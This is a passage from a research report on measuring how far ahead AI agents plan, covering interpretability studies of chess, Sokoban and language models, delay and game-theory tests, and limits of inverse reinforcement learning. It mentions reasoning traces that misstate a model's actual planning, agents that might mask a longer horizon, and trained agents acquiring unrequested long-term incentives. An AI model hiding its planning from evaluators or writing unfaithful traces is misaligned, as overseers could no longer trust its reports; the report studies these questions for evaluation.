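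Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for planning that leaves no written trace. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). This network picks a move in a single pass, with no search program, and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its moves alone can't show whether it looks ahead or recognises patterns.

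The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until two plies later.

To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board where the knight move was no longer best. They then copied the activity for one square from that run into the run on the original board, a technique called activation patching. Across all the puzzles, patching the destination square of the third ply had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent cut was from 50% to about 37%.

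They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the third ply correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

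Three plies reach the player's next move, so P is at least 1 in these positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Patching the fifth had a clear effect in some types of position and almost none in others. A probe predicted the seventh better than chance but with low accuracy, and Cruz places the network's limit near there. Looking ahead to the seventh ply would mean P = 3. Cruz also found that disrupting the squares in one promising line often made the network switch to another, which suggests that it considers more than one.

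These numbers come from puzzles with one clear best line, which the researchers picked because the puzzles seemed to require look-ahead. In a quiet position, the network may look less far ahead, or not look ahead at all.

Look-ahead inside a network also doesn't guarantee a far-sighted move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles that the same network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An observer who saw only the moves in those puzzles would underestimate how far ahead the network had looked.

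### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

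The researchers trained probes to read, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

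To find out whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They then changed its internal activity so that the squares on the short route were marked as "never" and the first square of the long route was marked as the way to go. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in at most 34% of cases.

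The intervention shows that the plan guides behaviour, but it doesn't give a value for P. The probes predict what will next happen on each square, however far in the future, so a plan can cover the rest of the level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Particular parts of the network's memory store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and learned connections extend the route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

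### Planning inside language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the model's internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word there and inserted another, the model wrote a line with a different ending. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

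The plan therefore reached one line ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a simpler technique and found similar behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It also covered question answering, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Changing the internal activity at the end of the question could alter both the answer and the words leading up to it.

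How far ahead such plans reach depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's early processing overlapped with its later processing. The overlap faded within a few tokens when the model generated text from a formal grammar. It lasted longer when the model had to find a path through a network of points, and the early processing in that task held more information about the second point on the path than about the first.

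*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* found evidence of shorter look-ahead. It used probes trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its written reasoning. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probes could roughly predict the answer from early activity.

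This doesn't contradict the rhyming result, because a poet can choose the last word first and write towards it, but nobody can know whether a count is odd before finishing it. A model could plan the whole counting procedure without knowing its outcome, and a probe for the final answer would miss the plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out a related limit of earlier probing studies. The researchers fixed in advance how many steps ahead to look, so a probe trained to read four tokens ahead couldn't detect a plan for the fortieth.

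None of these language-model studies measures P. The chess and Sokoban studies come closer to doing so.

### When writing, internal activity and moves disagree

The case for planning is strongest when a far-sighted move, an internal representation of the later steps, and a successful intervention all support it. The studies of chess puzzles and Sokoban levels provide all three kinds of evidence. Neither network produces written reasoning, so look-ahead doesn't require it.

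A written trace can overstate or understate the planning horizon. In four-in-a-row, models wrote out lines of play that seem to have had little effect on their moves, so the depth of the trace overstated the horizon. In the rhyming example, the model planned a word that it had not yet mentioned, so the text up to that point understated the horizon. A model can also write a trace to carry out a plan it has already made. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* points to a case where Claude settled on the number a calculation should reach and then wrote steps that led there.

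If a trace is deeper than the depth estimated from the moves, the moves are the better guide to P, because P counts only the consequences that affect the choice. The deletion test is useful because it measures whether the text changes the move. Without such a test, the depth of a trace measures only how much the model wrote about the future.

Look-ahead is harder to estimate when an agent's moves and internal activity disagree. If a network represents a good line five plies deep but plays a short-sighted move, its horizon for that move was short, but it can evidently look further and might do so in another position. An evaluator concerned about what a system could do should report both the short horizon of the move and the deeper look-ahead found inside the network. If the moves are far-sighted but researchers find no look-ahead inside, the agent may be running on a stored policy, or the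 researchers may have looked in the wrong place. A failed search for a plan is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

Many evaluators can't make these comparisons. For 13 of the 27 models in the four-in-a-row tournament, the developers provided only summaries of the reasoning, and changing a model's internal activity requires access to its weights. An evaluator without the full reasoning or the weights has to infer look-ahead from the model's choices.

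## Moving the future and watching the present choice

An evaluator who sees only an agent's choices can still control the situations in which the agent makes them. The most direct way to test the agent's planning horizon is to change something d steps ahead, leave the present options exactly as they were, and check whether the present choice changes. The evaluator repeats this at longer distances and estimates P as the largest d at which the present choice still changes. Changing the future also helps when different horizons produce identical behaviour, because the evaluator can create a situation in which they would lead to different choices.

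The test works only if the agent knows about the change before it chooses, and if its choice affects what it receives later.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait d steps for 3 points. The evaluator runs ten trials each at d = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the agent waits in 9, 9, 8 and 1 of them, respectively.

The simplest explanation is a hard horizon, under which the agent counts rewards up to P steps away in full and anything later as zero. Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, an agent that counts the later reward compares 3 with 1 and waits 88% of the time, while one that doesn't compares 0 with 1 and waits 27% of the time. The table shows the predicted number of waits in ten for each candidate. The last row is an agent that discounts future rewards but has no hard horizon.

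| Agent | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | |
| P = 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −39.5 |
| P = 1 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −30.7 |
| P = 2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −21.8 |
| P = 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.7 | −15.9 |
| P = 8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | −31.1 |
| γ = 0.82, β = 3 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 2.4 | −17.0 |

The evaluator scores P = 4 by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of all forty choices. At the three shorter delays, each of the 26 waits adds −0.127 and each of the 4 refusals adds −2.127. At d = 8, the single wait adds −1.313 and each of the 9 refusals adds −0.313. The total is −15.9. Scores closer to zero are better, and P = 4 has the best score among the hard horizons. The observed choices are about 350 times as probable under P = 4 as under P = 2.

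The noise level affects the size of that lead. If β is fitted separately for each horizon, P = 2 improves to −21.5 and P = 8 to −25.2, but P = 4 still fits best. The choice of delays matters more, because horizons of 4, 5, 6 and 7 all predict the same choices in this test. The result therefore supports only a horizon of at least 4 and less than 8, and narrowing that range would take trials at the delays in between.

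The evaluator should also run trials in which waiting earns no reward. A language model might wait because patience sounds sensible, or because it tends to pick the second option in a list. If it waits in nine out of ten of these trials, its waiting at d = 4 is no evidence that it considered the reward.

### A hard horizon or a discount factor

The discounting agent fits almost as well as P = 4. It values 3 points at 2.46 after one step, 2.02 after two, 1.36 after four and 0.61 after eight, so it also prefers to wait at the first three delays and to take the one point at the last. The data are less than three times as probable under P = 4 as under the discounting agent. With slightly different settings, γ = 0.8 and β = 2.5, the discounting agent scores −16.5, and the data are less than twice as probable under P = 4.

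Raising the reward at d = 8 from 3 points to 12 would separate the two explanations faster than running more trials of the same kind. The discounting agent now values the reward at 2.45 and waits 99% of the time. The agent with P = 4 still values it at zero and waits 27% of the time, as before. The agent with the hard horizon is therefore 58 times as likely to refuse, so a few trials are usually enough. An agent that was masking a longer horizon could also refuse the 12 points, but it would lose 11 points each time.

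A more thorough version searches for the smallest reward that makes the agent wait at each delay. For the discounting agent, that reward rises smoothly, from about 1.2 points at one step to 1.5 at two, 2.2 at four and 4.9 at eight. The agent with P = 4 will wait up to four steps for anything above 1 point, but no amount will make it wait for eight. In practice, the evaluator can only show that the agent refused every amount offered, which very steep discounting beyond the fourth step would also explain.

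Even without noise, an agent's choices only narrow its discount factor, γ, to a range. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, describe an agent that can have 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 point at every later step. Waiting is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above 1/2, so an agent that waits shows only that its discount factor is at least 1/2. In a larger example with four situations and two actions in each, the best set of actions changes only at γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.91, so an agent with a factor of 0.4 behaves exactly like one with 0.9. In the delay test, waiting four steps for 3 points but not eight would put γ between 0.76 and 0.87.

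Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume that the observer knows all the rewards and sees what the agent does in every situation. They also assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards with no cut-off. Their method would therefore return a discount factor for an agent with P = 4, and the observer could not tell from the result that the agent had a hard horizon.

Doubt about whether the reward will arrive can also look like discounting. An agent that believes the experiment has an 18% chance of ending at each step behaves like one with γ = 0.82. The evaluator can reduce this problem by letting the agent see delayed rewards arrive reliably before the test begins.

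### An early test with trained agents

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether a learning system acts to gain later rewards. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. The agent earns more in each round by defecting, but cooperating makes the next round more profitable. If cooperating reduces the agent's score by 1 point now and adds 3 points in the next round, the choice is the same as in the delay test at d = 1.

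The researchers trained agents to maximise only the present round's reward, with a discount factor of 0. An agent passes if it always defects, and fails if it gives up reward now to gain more in the next round. Agents trained with ordinary methods passed. Agents trained with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed, as did agents trained with a method that runs several side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

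The copying explains how long-term behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it. An agent that happens to cooperate creates better conditions for itself, so it tends to have a higher score when agents are chosen for copying. The researchers also built a prediction task with the same structure. Each agent predicts two random quantities that average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the agent predicts slightly more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the agent's average squared error now, but lowers its total error over the two steps if the other quantity's variance is larger than 0.25.

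Krueger and colleagues removed the effect in both tasks by rotating the agents through copies of the environment, so that an agent's sacrifice benefited whichever agent came next. The same method did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

A failed test does not prove that P is at least 1, because the agents changed during training and selection may have kept a stored policy that cooperates. To check, an evaluator could stop the training, tell the agent that cooperation no longer brings any benefit in the next round, and see what it does. An agent that considers the next round should start defecting at once, provided it can take in the new information, while one following a stored policy would keep cooperating.

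### Taking away a later option

Removing a later option can reveal planning just as changing a reward can. Suppose a traveller makes a detour to pick up a key that opens a door further along the route. If someone blocks the door and tells the traveller, the detour becomes pointless, and a traveller who was planning ahead will skip it. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure called the strategic link score:

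score = (probability of the early decision) − (probability of the early decision when the later one is unavailable)

The score is 1 if the agent always fetches the key when the door works and never does when it is blocked, and 0 if blocking the door makes no difference. In one maze, the agent's first two moves towards the key were strongly linked to its ninth move, which took it through the door. The first of those moves depended on something eight steps ahead, which corresponds to a P of at least 8.

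The score can distinguish agents that behave identically. In one example, an agent chooses twice between A and B, under one of two sets of rewards. A always gives 1 under both sets. Under the first set, B gives 0.5 the first time the agent chooses it and 2.5 the second time. Under the second set, B always gives 1.5. The best plan in both cases is to choose B twice, for a total of 3. The evaluator then removes B from the second choice. Under the first set, starting with B would now give a total of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while starting with A gives 2, so the agent switches to A and the score is 1. Under the second set, starting with B gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is still more than the 2 from starting with A, so the agent doesn't switch and the score is 0.

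A far-sighted agent can score 0. Under the second set of rewards, B is the better first choice whether or not the agent looks ahead, so neither kind of agent has a reason to change. The evaluator has to pick a later option that would affect a far-sighted agent's first choice. The score also may not reveal a plan that has a backup. If the key opens two doors and either leads to a shortcut, the detour to get the key is still worthwhile when one of them is blocked.

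### Closing a road

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also applied the score to a traffic simulator, where many drivers together produce a flow of traffic that no one designed. The drivers travel from one entry to one exit along a main road with ten junctions, J1 to J10. At each junction they can switch to a highway, which has a higher speed limit but makes the journey longer. In light traffic, staying on the main road throughout is quicker. The researchers then closed the main road just after J10. Every driver now had to use the highway eventually, so the best response was to join it at J1 and drive at the higher speed limit for longer.

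Most of the change happened at J9, where the share of drivers who stayed on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. A routing policy that the researchers optimised for all drivers together responded at J1 instead. In this report's terms, a response at J9 to a closure at J10 means P = 1, and a response at J1 means P = 9. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez give the second figure as ten junctions because they also count the junction where the driver is.

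They conclude that the drivers responded rather myopically. However, the closure also changed behaviour at J1, in the opposite direction, with more drivers staying on the main road than before. If P is the largest distance at which choices respond, this would give P = 9. Their explanation is that some drivers had been avoiding the main road because of congestion, which the closure reduced. Those drivers could have been reacting to the traffic in front of them. Because the closure changed present conditions as well as future ones, the test no longer isolated the effect of the future.

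How drivers respond at J9 also depends on when they learn of the closure. A driver who learns of it only on reaching J9 will turn off there, however far ahead they plan. When the agent is a language model, the evaluator can control for both problems by announcing the change in the prompt before the first decision and keeping every other word the same.

### Working backwards from a known end

A game with a known last round offers another way to change the future. In backward induction, a player works out what will happen in the last round, uses the answer to decide what to do in the round before, and continues back to the present. To do this from the first round, the player must consider every later one.

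Experiments show that people seldom look ahead unprompted. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) describes a game in which two people divide $5.00. The first player proposes a split. If the second player rejects it, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and the second player proposes a split. If the first player rejects that, $1.25 remains and the first player makes the final proposal.

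In the last round, a selfish first player could keep nearly all of the $1.25. The second player must therefore offer about $1.25 in the middle round, which leaves $1.25 for the second player. So the first player should open by offering $1.25 and keep $3.75. Players with shorter horizons would make different offers. With P = 0, a selfish first player ignores the later rounds and offers almost nothing, expecting the second player to prefer a few cents to zero. With P = 1, the first player sees that the second player could claim nearly all of the $2.50 in the middle round, but doesn't look ahead to the last round, and so offers $2.50.

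An offer of $2.50 is also an even split, so a fair-minded player would make it without looking ahead. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) dealt with this by having some people play against a computer that they knew would play perfectly and had no feelings. Offers averaged $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to the computer, which is still well above the $1.25 predicted by backward induction. Fairness and doubts about the other player's reasoning therefore seem to explain only 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between offers to people and that prediction.

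After being taught backward induction, people offered the computer $1.22. They could reason this way but hadn't been doing it. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11, so even people who understood the method did not apply it mechanically.

Johnson and colleagues also hid the amounts for each round on a computer display and recorded which ones people looked at and for how long. Someone working backwards needs the last amount first, but they found that people did not look at the amounts in the order or for the length of time that working backwards would require. An evaluator could similarly make an AI agent request the payoffs of each round separately and log the requests. An agent that never requests the third-round payoffs can't have used them, unless it guessed them from the first two rounds.

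### What language models do in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games. Ten of these measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt included the total number of rounds, which was ten, and the current round number. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games and all opponents.

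| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People playing games of known length usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, so some models cooperated less than people and others much more.

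The sudden drop in the Gemini 3 models requires little foresight, although Affonso interprets it as a sign that they understand finite games better than their overall cooperation suggests. The first four models in the table played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with P = 1 compares cooperating now and defecting next round, which earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, with defecting twice, which earns 5 + 1 = 6. It therefore cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10, exactly as an agent with P = 9 does. Last-round defection after steady cooperation therefore suggests only that P is at least 1.

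GPT-5 Nano's play is even less informative, because the shortest and longest planning horizons in the test lead to the same choices. A myopic agent defects in every round because defecting always gives the higher immediate payoff. An agent that reasons all the way back from round 10, and expects its opponent to do the same, also defects in every round.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed no reaction to the last round. The rise in its cooperation rate from 55.6% to 56.9% amounts to one game out of 72. Its average is well below 100% because it stopped cooperating with opponents that defected. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Affonso suggests that models like this one may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction to such decisions. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake, like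 the fair-minded trustee in the trust game, has no reason to stop in round 10, so its behaviour there doesn't show how far ahead it plans.

### Why Teo found no last-round defection

Teo ran a related experiment on the Qwen 2.5 models, using a public goods game, and found no drop in contributions at the end. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 of a token while the group gains. A selfish player with nothing further to gain from the others should contribute nothing.

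Teo compared a game with ten rounds, one in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and one whose length was not stated. A further test added the sentence "This is the final round." to the prompt. The 32B model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more in the game with no fixed end than in the ten-round game, depending on the sampling temperature. The smaller models showed no such difference. With the final-round sentence added, the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise.

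Teo reconciles the two papers by suggesting that backward induction may appear only at larger scales, since Affonso's frontier models are larger than any of the Qwen models. Size may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Claude Opus 4.6 is also a frontier model and did not defect at the end either. The two experiments also differed in their games, their opponents and the training of the models.

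The prompts may matter as well. When comparing game lengths, Teo used the neutral prompt, asking models how many tokens to put in the pot without telling them to maximise their own earnings. Only the competitive prompt mentioned those earnings. A model that took the group's total as its goal would be right to contribute in the last round. The example final-round prompt in Teo's appendix also contradicts itself, because it gives the game's length as ten rounds, lists the results of two, and then announces the final round. If the models saw prompts like that, some may have given little weight to the announcement.

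The number of future rounds alone can't easily explain why the 32B model contributed more in the game with no fixed end. With an 80% chance of continuing, a player in that game can expect four more rounds on average, while a player in round 1 of the ten-round game has nine more. Backward reasoning could explain the difference, because a player who expects no cooperation in a known final round has less reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Without a known final round, this reasoning has no starting point. However, the model's behaviour in the announced final round gives no sign that it reasoned this way. Teo therefore concludes that the model recalled a general association between cooperation and games without a fixed end.

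*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) matches the expected lengths of its games better. It compares prisoner's dilemmas of exactly 1, 2 and 4 rounds with games that continue after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, which last 1, 2 and 4 rounds on average. A difference in play between the two kinds of game therefore can't come from their expected length.

### Reacting to the words "final round"

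A model can defect in the last round without having planned to. The phrase "round 10 of 10" may be enough to prompt defection, because advice to defect at the end is common in texts about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that had learned to cooperate until it reads that the game is ending would make the same choices as Gemini 3 Pro without considering the future in any of the first nine rounds.

Backward induction would affect earlier rounds too. If two players both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 earns neither of them anything later, so both should defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning then removes the reason to cooperate in round 8. Each step moves the start of defection one round earlier, and a player who completes all nine steps never cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in both round 8 and round 9, so its choices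 show no sign of even one such step. Against tit-for-tat it had no reason to take that step, since defecting from round 9 would have lowered its total from 32 points to 30. To test for backward induction, an evaluator would need an opponent that the model expects to reason the same way.

The evaluator can also change the wording and the future separately:

- Announce a final round, but add that the same partner will play another game afterwards and will remember this one. A model that considers the future has a reason to keep cooperating, while a model that reacts to the phrase will defect.
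- Leave out the phrase and let the model work out the end from a rule, for instance that play stops once the two players have earned 60 points between them.
- Move the end from round 10 to round 7 and check whether any change in the earlier rounds moves with it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a case that looks more like anticipation. Two agents running on Gemini Pro played firms that each choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price for both. If each firm pursues only its own profit, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If they cooperate, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28. The agents reached the cooperative level by round 5. In round 9, one of them raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round it produced 5.25, its most profitable reply to an opponent producing 4.5. The words "final round" alone can't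 explain the increase in round 9, which came earlier, but a learned habit of cooperating less towards the end could.

### Stating or omitting the length of the game

In the same study, the prompt largely determined how far ahead the agents appeared to look. When told to maximise their earnings "for THIS round only" and ignore future rounds, the agents chose the most profitable immediate reply and settled at the selfish outcome. When told the number of rounds and asked for the highest total, they recognised that the game was repeated and changed their choices slowly and cautiously. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to waver at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and how they did so depended heavily on the model.

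An agent also can't respond to an end that it doesn't know about. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt gave only the current round number, not the total. The models cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward induction strategy. The second version withdrew the comparison because the models had no known final round to reason back from.

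In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models the probability that the game would end after any given round, and varied it between tournaments. This probability works like a discount factor. At a 10% chance of ending, a player can expect nine more rounds, at 25% three more, and at 75% only a third of a round. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, a selfish player earns more by cooperating if the chance of ending is below 50%. At 75%, constant cooperation with this partner earns 4 points on average, while defection earns 5.3.

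A far-sighted selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner at 10% and 25% and defect at 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defection at 75%, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. Both are small models that newer ones have replaced. Gemini's switch is evidence that it used the information about the future, though a rule such as "defect when the game is likely to end soon" would be enough to produce the switch.

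The models' explanations often mentioned the chance of the game ending, but a model can mention that chance without calculating how it affects future payoffs. In one game with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini gave that chance as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term" and defected. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, against which continued cooperation would have earned more points.

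The wavering that Yao and colleagues saw can also produce a misleading fit. Suppose an agent in the delay test behaves as if P = 0 in half of its runs and P = 8 in the other half. Over many runs, it will wait about 57% of the time at every delay. A fit that assumes one horizon and lets the noise vary will give P = 8 with a lot of noise, which describes neither kind of run. The evaluator can catch this by looking at each run separately, because the agent will wait in most trials of some runs and in few trials of others.

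## What behaviour alone cannot settle

In the delay test, an agent that waits four steps for 3 points seems to be looking four steps ahead, assuming it wants the points. An agent that liked waiting for its own sake would make the same choice with a planning horizon of zero. Such an explanation always exists, because for any far-sighted agent one can construct a myopic agent that makes the same choices equally often.

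### A myopic agent that matches a far-sighted one

Let r(s, a) be the agent's immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. As before, Q(s, a) is the action's total value over the planning horizon, and a softmax agent picks a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)).

We can define a new one-step reward, r′(s, a) = Q(s, a). A myopic agent with this reward considers only the present step, so it picks a with probability proportional to exp(β·r′(s, a)). Since r′ equals Q, the two agents choose each action with the same probability in every situation. Any record of choices is therefore equally probable under both, so a longer record doesn't help distinguish them. In one fixed environment, an observer can't identify the planning horizon without knowing the reward or restricting what it can be.

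Suppose a carver can sell a block of wood for 2 or start carving it. Once the figure is half-carved, the carver can sell it for 1 or finish it. It can then sell the finished figure for 4 or keep it and earn nothing. The carver cares only about money, doesn't discount, has P = 2, and expects to make the best choice at each later stage.

| Situation | Option | Money now (r) | Value with P = 2 (Q) | Reward of the myopic carver (r′) |
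|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | sell | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Block | carve | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half-carved | sell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-carved | carve | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Finished | sell | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finished | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the far-sighted carver starts on the block 88% of the time, finishes a half-carved figure 95% of the time and sells a finished one 98% of the time. The myopic carver does exactly the same, because it enjoys each stage of carving as much as earning 4. A myopic carver that cared only about money would start on the block 12% of the time. The observer can therefore rule out a myopic carver that cares only about money, but can't tell the far-sighted carver from a myopic one that enjoys carving.

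### Changing the environment

Suppose the carver's fine chisel breaks, and the carver knows that trying to finish a figure will now ruin it. A carver that starts on the block can now do no better than sell a half-carved figure for 1. The far-sighted carver's value for starting drops from 4 to 1, so it starts only 27% of the time. The myopic carver still enjoys carving as much as before and starts 88% of the time. In this single choice, the far-sighted carver is about six times as likely as the myopic one to sell the block uncarved.

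The two carvers behave differently when the chisel is broken because Q depends on where actions lead, while r′ stays the same. But the myopic explanation could still fit if its reward also depended on the chisel, with starting on the block worth 4 when the chisel works and 1 when it is broken. A myopic carver with this reward would behave like the far-sighted one in both environments.

A broken fine chisel may not affect how much a carver enjoys the first stage of carving, which doesn't need that chisel, but it could, because people often enjoy work less when they know it is pointless. An observer can therefore infer how far ahead an agent is planning from its response to a change in the environment only if the observer can assume that the change doesn't affect the present reward.

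### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. They prove that an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, but assumes nothing about the planner, cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce the same behaviour.

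The same behaviour can fit several combinations of planner and reward. A greedy planner fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. A planner that always picks the worst action fits if that reward is negated, so that the agent's actual actions get -1. An "indifferent" planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is, so it fits even if the reward is zero everywhere. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity.

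The result is so broad because it allows any planner. Someone estimating a planning horizon would normally consider only agents that add up rewards over P steps, which excludes the perverse and indifferent planners. But both carvers add up rewards this way, so restricting the planner doesn't identify the horizon.

### When the observer knows the discount factor or the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume much more about the planner. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour.) Their agents discount by a constant factor γ with no cut-off, and get a small bonus for varying their choices, which makes them follow the softmax rule. The observer knows γ, the amount of noise and where every action leads. Even then, the observer can assign any value v(s) to each situation and find a reward that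 fits:

r(s, a) = (1/β)·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in situation s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the situation that comes next. In the carver's case, the observer must infer six rewards from only three independent probabilities, which leaves three numbers free.

If γ = 0 and v is each situation's true value to the far-sighted agent, the formula gives r = Q, the reward of the myopic equivalent. If v is 0 everywhere, the last two terms vanish and γ drops out. Agents with the resulting reward make the same choices whatever their discount factor, because every situation they could reach is worth the same to them.

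Cao and colleagues also prove that a second set of observations can remove most of this ambiguity. Suppose two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in environments where the same actions have different effects. If the observer knows these differences and they are large enough, at most one reward fits both agents, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect choices.

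Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues consider the opposite case, where the observer knows the reward and wants to infer the discount factor, γ. The values of γ that fit a set of choices can form two separate ranges, and the result is sensitive to small mistakes by the agent. In their example with four situations, one set of choices is optimal only if γ is at least 0.91. If the observer allows the agent to fall short of the optimum, with a tolerance of 0.1, the same choices fit any γ from 0.09 upwards.

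In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to other ways of weighing the future, including a hard cut-off like P, which they call bounded planning. They assume that the agent makes softmax choices, that the task always ends within a limited number of steps, and that the observer knows exactly how the agent weighs the future.

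The reward is still ambiguous, which matters for prediction. Suppose an observer knows that a model has P = 0, infers its reward, and wants to predict what a successor with the same reward and P = 5 would do. In nearly every environment, another reward fits the first model's choices equally well but would lead the successor to behave differently.

Skalse and Abate also show that agents can weigh the future identically and still behave differently. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and a reward of 30 arrives one step after the exercise. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before it buys the membership, the plan to buy it and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers to go ahead. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

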